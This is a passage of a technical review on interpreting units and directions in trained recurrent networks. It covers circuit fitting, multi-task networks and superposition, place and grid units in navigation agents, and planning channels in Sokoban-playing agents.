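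A network with two nodes, whose activities are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two units shows how the embedding works. Let unit 1's activity be $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and unit 2's be $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the units' activities are 1.0 and 0.5. Each unit mixes both nodes, but applying the same weights to the units recovers the nodes' activities: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A label such as "motion node" can therefore be accurate even though no single unit represents motion alone.

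Langdon and Engel's main example was a network of 50 ReLU units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in the units' activity. Its context nodes inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant stimulus, as in Tolmachev and Engel's ReLU networks, and its stimulus nodes excite the matching choice node.

#### Testing the circuit's predictions

A good fit could still describe the wrong mechanism, so Langdon and Engel made two further checks. First, if the circuit is really embedded in the network, the full matrix of recurrent weights should contain it:

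$$Q^{T}\,W_{rec}\,Q \approx w_{rec}$$

Here $w_{rec}$ contains the small circuit's recurrent weights. The two sides had a correlation of 0.89. The match is impressive because the fitting used the network's activity and outputs but not its weights.

Second, they changed individual connections in the small circuit and made the equivalent changes in the full network. To change the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\delta$, they added $\delta\,q_i q_j^{T}$ to the full weight matrix, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. In the two-unit example, weakening the connection from node 1 to node 2 by 1 lowers two of the four weights between the units, by 0.48 and 0.64, and raises the other two, by 0.36 and 0.48. This pattern would be hard to guess from looking at the units one by one.

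The small circuit predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes would make the network sensitive to colour when it should judge only motion. It also predicted that weakening the connection from the red node to the "right" choice node would lead to fewer "right" choices when colour is relevant. Both changes had the predicted effects in the full network. These tests are more informative than silencing a group of units, because each prediction specifies which connection matters and what kind of error weakening it will cause.

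Langdon and Engel repeated the analysis on 200 networks with different starting weights. The best fits to any one network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the circuits of different networks fell into three groups. Circuits in two of the groups inhibited some stimulus nodes more strongly than others. Circuits in all three groups suppressed the irrelevant stimulus, so a description based on that suppression applies to more networks than one based on an exact set of connections.

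The method makes strong assumptions. Langdon and Engel choose the number of nodes in advance and tie each one to an input or an output, so the circuit can't reveal a variable that nobody thought of. To check that the fitted connections depended on the network's activity, they also fitted circuits to activity shuffled between conditions. These circuits could still do the task, but their connections were more varied.

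They also fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and again found that the context suppressed the irrelevant stimulus. When they removed the model's recurrent connections, the directions they found in the same recordings showed much less suppression. The suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made errors, as the circuit predicts. But the circuit's subspace accounted for only 11% of the total variance in the neurons' activity in one monkey and 7% in the other.

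### Many tasks in shared units

Networks trained on one task can use a single small circuit, but a brain area has to support many tasks. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, analyse a network whose recurrent weights are a sum of parts, one for each task:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} D^{(\mu)} \sum_{r=1}^{R} m_i^{(\mu,r)}\, n_j^{(\mu,r)}$$

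$P$ is the number of tasks, and $D^{(\mu)}$ is the strength of task $\mu$. Each task's part is low-rank, so it needs only $2R$ numbers per unit. The numbers $m$ and $n$ are random and independent across units, so every unit contributes to every task. Silencing a random tenth of the units would weaken all the tasks by about a tenth. Each task has its own subspace, but a task label would not fit any group of units.

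Even when these subspaces are at right angles, the tasks interfere because they share the units' gain, which is the average slope of the activation function. Suppose each task has one dimension, and its activity grows whenever its strength times the gain is above 1. If task 1 has a strength of 2, its activity grows until it has lowered the gain to 0.5. If task 2 has a strength of 1.6, its strength times the gain is then only 0.8, so its activity dies away, although it could have sustained itself alone.

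Adding more tasks causes a second problem. The subspaces of random tasks overlap slightly, and when there are many tasks relative to the number of units, these overlaps add up to chaotic activity in which no task dominates. Marschall and colleagues show that a modest increase in one task's strength can then select that task. Just above the strength needed for this, single units still fluctuate chaotically, but activity in the selected task's subspace is almost free of noise, so a direction label would be reliable.

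In this model, an input into a task's subspace cannot select that task alone, because it changes the gain for every task equally. Trained networks can switch tasks using only a rule input, so their units must have some structure that the model lacks. This could be populations that respond differently to context, like the three in Barbosa and colleagues' network. The model also assumes that tasks share no parts, whereas trained networks reuse motifs. The journal *eLife* published the model and rated the evidence solid, but its reviewers questioned whether the activity is chaotic and what determines the overlap between tasks.

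Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, prove that the number of functional types of unit in a network depends on the dimensionality of its activity. As the variance beyond the first $n$ dimensions approaches zero, the number of types approaches $n$. Random mixing therefore requires high-dimensional activity. They confirm the prediction in trained networks whose dimensionality they controlled and in recordings from across the mouse brain.

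Fanthomme and Monasson's networks don't contradict this, even though their units mixed a few running totals in every possible ratio. The theorem applies to activity after the activation function, and only the summed inputs to those units were low-dimensional. A researcher could use the dimensionality of the activity as an early hint about whether to label types of unit or directions.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

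In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers who study language models often use "superposition" to describe units that respond to several unrelated features, and Saha and colleagues at first do too. They later separate the question of how a network stores features from whether its computations can be silenced independently.

The motion and colour example at the start of this section has mixed selectivity without superposition, because two units carry two signals and a weighted sum recovers each signal perfectly. Suppose instead that two units have to store three features, each either on or off. The best arrangement is to point the features in directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is on, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along each of the others gives −0.5. If two features are on, reading along each of their directions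 gives 0.5, and reading along the third gives −1. A threshold of 0.25 therefore identifies which features are on in both cases.

But if all three are on, their contributions cancel, and the activity is the same as when all three are off. Superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

When each unit is one dimension, superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units. At least one unit then has to respond to more than one feature, so superposition always produces mixed selectivity. But mixed selectivity doesn't always involve superposition. The neurons that Rigotti and colleagues analysed spread three task variables over as many as 24 dimensions, which is almost the opposite of superposition. Superposition is also largely unnecessary in a network of 256 units with 20 inputs, though it may still occur.

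If a network mixes a few variables without superposition, an invertible map can give each variable its own axis. With superposition there aren't enough axes, so a researcher needs a method that looks for more directions than the network has dimensions, such as a sparse autoencoder. Saha and colleagues' method might still separate two broad functions in such a network, because each function's subspace can contain many overlapping features.

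### What a direction label leaves unproved

Finding a direction that encodes a variable doesn't show that the network uses that direction. In the ten networks that chose between motion and colour, Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the motion evidence. It explained 77% of the variance in that evidence, and the corresponding direction for colour explained 76%. Removing either direction from the activity at every time step lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

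Redundancy could explain this, since other directions might carry the same evidence. Langdon and Engel's experiment is less open to this objection because they added activity instead of removing it. They trained a decoder to read the motion evidence from their 50-unit network. The evidence along the decoder's direction was equally strong whether or not motion was relevant. Pushing the activity in that direction hardly changed the network's choices, while an equally strong push along the small circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them. If the network had been using the decoder's direction, even as one of several redundant directions, the extra activity should have influenced the choice.

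The result of silencing a direction also depends on what the researcher chooses to preserve. In the earlier example, motion was along (1, 0) and colour along (0.8, 0.6). Removing motion by rotation leaves a colour signal of strength 1 at (0, 0.6), while removing it with the invertible map leaves the signal at (0.8, 0.6). Both interventions silence motion, but the network continues from different states. When two directions are nearly parallel, separating them magnifies any other activity that falls between them, and silencing could then push the network into states it never normally reaches. A label based on an invertible map should therefore include the map's condition number.

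A label for a subspace doesn't extend to the directions within it. Rotating the axes inside a 15-dimensional motion subspace changes every axis, but silencing the whole subspace still has the same effect. The subspace's name may also be too specific. The "Anti subspace" passed a test against DM1, but the network had nine other tasks, and the network may need the same subspace for several of them. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to more than two functions at once.

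Saha and colleagues use the same map at every time step. This suits a network that keeps each variable in a fixed place, but Cueva and colleagues found that many units change their tuning when a second item enters memory. In a task like theirs, a direction that stores the first cue in one delay might store nothing useful in the next. Silencing the direction in one delay at a time would show when its label applies.

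## What happens in agents trained by reward

The networks described so far mostly learned from correct answers, on trials a researcher designed. In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent, and training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. In a maze or a game, those actions also determine what the agent sees next. Nobody fixes the conditions or ensures that every combination of variables occurs equally often. An agent that has learned to go straight to the reward, for example, rarely visits places off its route.

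As a result, an agent's position, plan and expected reward tend to change together. Suppose an agent always walks from left to right along a corridor with five positions to reach food at position 5, and that each step of delay multiplies the expected reward by 0.8. One of its hidden units simply tracks position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's activity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
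| Expected reward, food at position 5 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Expected reward, food at position 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

When the food is at position 5, the unit's activity correlates at 0.99 with expected reward, so a researcher could easily label it a "reward unit". When the food is at position 1 and the agent approaches from the right, the correlation is −0.99. Over equal numbers of both kinds of run, the correlation is zero, which shows that the label is wrong.

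Moving the food helps separate expected reward from position only if the network can detect the change. An agent that has always found food at position 5 will still expect it there, so its expected reward will still match its position. The researcher therefore has to train the agent with food in different places, which may change the units. In Dorrell and colleagues' simulated rooms, units separated position from reward only when the reward's location varied enough. If position and reward always varied together in training, the network may have no separate units for them, and "position unit" would be no more accurate a label than "reward unit".

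Silencing hidden units is also harder to interpret in an agent, because one wrong turn changes what the agent sees afterwards. A low final score may therefore reflect a single error. A cleaner test is to start from a recorded state, silence the units for one step and check only the next action.

### Reward-trained and supervised networks

*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares networks of 250 ReLU units trained in two ways on the context-dependent decision task. Some learned from reward, using the common algorithm PPO, and others learned from the correct answers. Training stopped when a network reached 95% accuracy. Every trial had the same stages, and the network's choices didn't affect which stimuli it saw, so the comparison isolates the learning method and doesn't cover the correlations that arise when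 an agent chooses its own path.

The researchers kept the stimulus on until the network's activity settled into a lasting pattern. In supervised networks, this was nearly always a fixed point. In reward-trained networks, the activity often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. Starting from a wider range of random weights made oscillations much more common in the reward-trained networks but had almost no effect on the supervised ones. The reward-trained networks still held the final decision at fixed points, one for each choice.

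In an oscillating network, a unit's activity changes even while the stimulus stays the same. A label based on one time step could depend on where in the cycle that step falls, so averaging over whole cycles is safer. But the oscillations may matter less in ordinary trials, because the test used a much longer stimulus than those trials do. Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help the network integrate evidence, but leave it to future work to disrupt them and see whether performance falls.

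The units fell into four groups: those that were silent, those active when the evidence in the relevant channel was positive, those active when it was negative, and those active for evidence of either sign. The positive and negative groups were about the same size in reward-trained networks but typically unequal in supervised networks, even though the two kinds of network had similar accuracy.

This is useful evidence about populations but weaker evidence about single units. The method compares each unit's responses with four ideal patterns and chooses the closest, so a unit that fits none of them well still gets a label. The choice also depends on an arbitrary code: 0 for silent, 1 for active only in context A, 2 for active only in context B, and 3 for active in both. Since the method uses squared differences, "only in A" differs from "only in B" by 1 but from "in both" by 4. Swapping the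 names of the two contexts could therefore change a unit's label.

Kononov and colleagues write that mixed selectivity developed in their networks, but do not say how many units were mixed. The definition of the positive group implies some mixing. If one stimulus has positive evidence in channel A and negative evidence in channel B, and another has the signs reversed, an ideal unit in the positive group responds to the first stimulus only in context A and to the second only in context B. This is the pattern 10, 2, 2, 10 again, which is nonlinear mixed for stimulus and context but pure for "evidence in the relevant channel". It is unclear how many units come close to this ideal, and the researchers did not silence any of the groups.

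### Place fields in a maze agent

An older study shows how correlated variables affect labels in an agent that moves. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 380 LSTM units to control an agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent walks up a central stem and hears a low or high tone halfway. At the top it turns left or right, then returns to the start along one of two arms. The rewards are on the left arm after a low tone and on the right arm after a high one.

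The network first learned to predict the wall colours while the researchers chose its route. It then learned to find the rewards, and could choose its actions at three points in the maze. It never received its position as an input.

Jude and Hennig scored each unit for the phase of the task with an index borrowed from research on rats:

$$DI_{phase} = \frac{F_{cue} - F_{choice}}{F_{cue} + F_{choice}}$$

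Here $F_{cue}$ and $F_{choice}$ are the unit's mean activity where the tone sounds and at the top of the stem, respectively. A similar index for turns compares mean activity on the upper stem before right and left turns. Both indices resemble FTV, but they compare means instead of variances. More units were strongly selective for phase than for turn, as in the rat hippocampus.

But the two phases also happen in different places, five steps apart. A unit that is active only where the tone sounds scores +1 for phase even if it tracks only position. The turn index avoids this problem because it compares activity at the same positions. However, the trained agent always follows the tone, so the index can't distinguish a unit that stores the tone from one that prepares the turn. Forcing the agent to turn against the tone would help to separate them.

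The indices also require non-negative activity, which is true of a neuron's firing rate but not always of an LSTM unit's output. Unless the activity is transformed first, values of 0.3 and −0.2 would give a phase index of 5, far outside the intended range of −1 to +1.

#### What "place cell" adds

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in a particular area, called its place field. Jude and Hennig defined a unit's place field as a connected area where its activity was above 30% of its peak. Of the 380 units, 163 had a place field at the start of the maze. About 97 of these (59.5%) were active there only in connection with rewards on one arm.

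The label "place cell for the start" is therefore incomplete for those 97 units. Since each lap also ends at the start, the difference more likely reflects the arm from which the agent has just returned. Jude and Hennig instead interpret the units as encoding the agent's destination, as some hippocampal neurons do, but the tone is random and comes only halfway up the stem, so the network has no information about the destination when the agent sets out.

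The label can also be wrong about where the agent is. Fifty-six percent of units were consistently active outside their place fields at the points where the agent heard a tone. When the researchers stopped the agent at the top of the stem, the position they decoded from the network moved ahead of it, first along the rewarded arm and then along the other. So a unit with a place field on the left arm could be active while the agent stood still elsewhere. Such a unit may represent the arm without indicating that the agent is there.

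During reward training, the place fields of 50 units moved forward to the reward sites. These units are real cases of the problem in the corridor example. Each could be a place unit or a reward unit, because the trained agent visits an arm only when that arm contains a reward. Sending the agent down the same arm with no reward there would distinguish the two possibilities.

Calling these units place cells compares them with cells in the hippocampus, which may suggest useful experiments. But the name is not evidence that the network needs the units to find its way, and Jude and Hennig didn't silence them to test this. The label "most active at the start after a left lap" is less impressive but more informative.

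### The debate over grid units

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many locations, which together form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help animals with path integration, which means keeping track of their position from their own movements.

In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM network on path integration. The network received speed and rate of turning as input, and had to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. A layer of 512 linear units sat between the LSTM and the output, and 129 of these units (25.2%) had grid-like responses. The proportion was similar when the researchers retrained the network 100 times.

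They then built this network into an agent that searched for a hidden goal. A second LSTM chose the actions and learned from reward. It received the linear layer's current activity and a stored copy of the layer's activity from the last time the agent had reached the goal.

This agent's grid units formed in the part that learned from correct answers about position, not from reward, though the agent is often used as an example of what reward learning can produce. The units appeared only when training included dropout.

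Banino and colleagues tested whether the agent used the grid-like units. When they silenced the most grid-like units in the stored goal signal, the agent averaged 126.1 points per episode, compared with 152.5 when they silenced units that were not grid-like. At 10 points per goal, that is a difference of between two and three goals per episode. The result supports the claim that the grid-like units matter more than others for returning to a goal. It is not a double dissociation, because the study reports no task in which silencing the other units hurt performance more.

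In another test, the researchers replaced the stored signal with the activity for a random location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it as if searching for the goal, which wasn't there. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the signal as a whole to represent the goal's location, but the signal also includes units that resemble head-direction cells and border cells.

#### The critique

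In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often training networks on path integration produces grid units. They trained over 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions and output targets. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as having them if a single unit scored high enough.

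Whether grid units appeared depended mainly on how the researchers encoded position in the training targets. No grid units appeared when the targets were coordinates or simple bumps of activity around each location. Grid units appeared mainly when each bump had a ring of inhibition around it, and only with particular settings. The width of the bumps determined the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with fields of different sizes and several fields per cell, the networks still tracked position well but the grid units disappeared.

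Other studies weaken the link between grid units and path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found grid-like units in a vision network that had no memory and so couldn't integrate a path. Whether such units appeared in a navigation network depended on technical settings such as the learning rate. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* learned to integrate paths without any grid units. The authors note that grid cells could still support path integration in the brain, or serve other purposes.

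"Grid unit" can still accurately describe a unit's response. The critique concerns why such units appear, whereas Banino and colleagues silenced them to test whether one agent used them. An agent can depend on units that arose from an arbitrary choice in training. But a grid-like response doesn't show that the task required it, or that the unit performs path integration.

A more direct test of that last claim did not support the label. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed different units from a recurrent network that integrated paths. The network relied on units whose responses looked more like bands than grids, and the units with high grid scores were not crucial. This shows that a unit can resemble the textbook neuron for a task that other units perform. It doesn't contradict the result of Banino and colleagues, who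 used a different network and measured how well an agent returned to a goal.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

The best evidence for labels in reward-trained agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. A recurrent network called DRC learned to play the game well from reward alone. It has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a set of hidden units, one for each square of the board, that share the same weights, so one label for a channel covers about 100 units.

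#### Reading a plan from directions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes, which are classifiers that read a weighted combination of units. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the picture of the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

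Prediction alone could reflect correlated variables, so Bush and colleagues used the probes to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and a direction of movement at the beginning of the long one. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

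| Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. The clearest result is for the box's path in layer 3, where the trained directions worked about 20 times as often as random ones. These tests support labels such as "the plan is to push this box right" for directions in the network's activity. Earlier, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that changing a probe's output changed the agent's moves, and that the probe for box directions had the strongest effect.

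#### Reading a plan from channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't necessary, because single channels already carried the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, the unit for a square is active if the agent will later push a box down from that square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of another DRC network and sorted them into groups. They then changed the activity in some of the groups, according to their labels, to make the agent take a different next action:

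| Group | Channels | Success in changing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Box's path, one direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent's path, one direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 | not reported |
| Targets, boxes or agent | 8 | not reported |
| No label | 21 | not reported |

The agent's path had a weaker effect. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to moves in which the agent was pushing a box, because the box's path then determines what the agent does. Bush and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In the levels they used to test the agent's path, the agent first had to walk to another part of the board, and changing its path nearly always worked.

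Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the channels keep the plan in memory. They erased what a channel had stored from the previous step but let it respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

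Editing labelled channels also changed the agent's actions more reliably than editing through probes. Edits to the agent's path changed its action 53.2% of the time through the channels, compared with 20.7% through an earlier probe. For the box's path, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. As in the corridor problem, when an agent's variables change together, a probe trained only to predict will use any channel that improves its predictions, whether or not that channel affects behaviour.

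The labels also helped to explain how the network plans. Its weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it. In one level, the researchers forced this negative activity to be positive in a single "box right" channel, and the network planned a route through the wall. Because the label predicts this specific mistake, the result supports the label more strongly than a lower score alone would.

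The researchers also used the labels to improve the agent. In large mazes, the activity in the path channels faded before a path was complete. After the researchers multiplied the weights that update the network's hidden state by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. It had previously failed on levels wider than 15 squares.

#### How far the labels go

Many of the labels are incomplete because they lack a time range. One box may have to move right from a square now, and another box may have to move down from the same square later. The network stores the later move in a separate long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first move. For "box down", the time range is roughly the next 10 steps in some channels and 10 to 50 steps ahead in others.

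Half of the channels have no simple label, since 29 combine several directions and 21 have no clear meaning. The labelled channels also encode more than their labels suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues used the board's contents and the agent's future moves to predict each channel's activity. For the box channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.66, so the predictions explained less than half of the variance. They consider this correlation a lower bound, because their yes-or-no variables couldn't capture gradual changes or plans that the network computed and then discarded.

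Most of the causal scores are for groups of channels, so they don't prove that every channel in a group matters. But the same types of channel appeared in four more networks trained from different starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels in each network for the paths of boxes or the agent, which suggests that the labels describe a solution that this design reliably learns.

The design probably makes labelling easier. Because all the units in a channel share their weights, the network doesn't have to learn separately what "box down" means at each square. However, the units' outputs pass through tanh functions and can be negative, which in the 20-task networks usually went with few clusters. One possible reason DRC differs is that its gates multiply each unit's activity separately. Rotating the activity would disrupt this multiplication, so single units may be a more natural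 basis here than in a standard tanh network. Nobody has tested this explanation in these agents.

### No count of mixed units

Direct measurements of mixed selectivity in reward-trained agents are lacking. None of these studies tested each hidden unit for interactions between task variables and reported how many had them. Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis adds up the separate effects of its variables, so it can't distinguish nonlinear mixing from other activity it leaves unexplained. Banino and colleagues found that 14 of their 129 grid-like units also depended on the direction the agent faced, but those units were trained on correct answers rather than reward.

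The closest evidence comes from Jude and Hennig's maze agent. About a quarter of its units (97) are active at the start of the maze only in connection with one arm, which means they combine location and arm nonlinearly. This count covers only one pair of variables at one location, so the total number of units that combine variables nonlinearly could be much higher.

Sokoban would suit this measurement because a researcher can design levels that break the usual correlations. For example, four levels could place a box on the same square but vary whether the agent must push it down or right, and whether the agent starts near the box or far from it. If each level has only one solution, a competent agent will produce all four conditions by its own choices. The interaction between push direction and distance would then show whether a unit in a "box down" channel signals the planned push wherever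 the agent is, or only when the agent is close enough to push soon.
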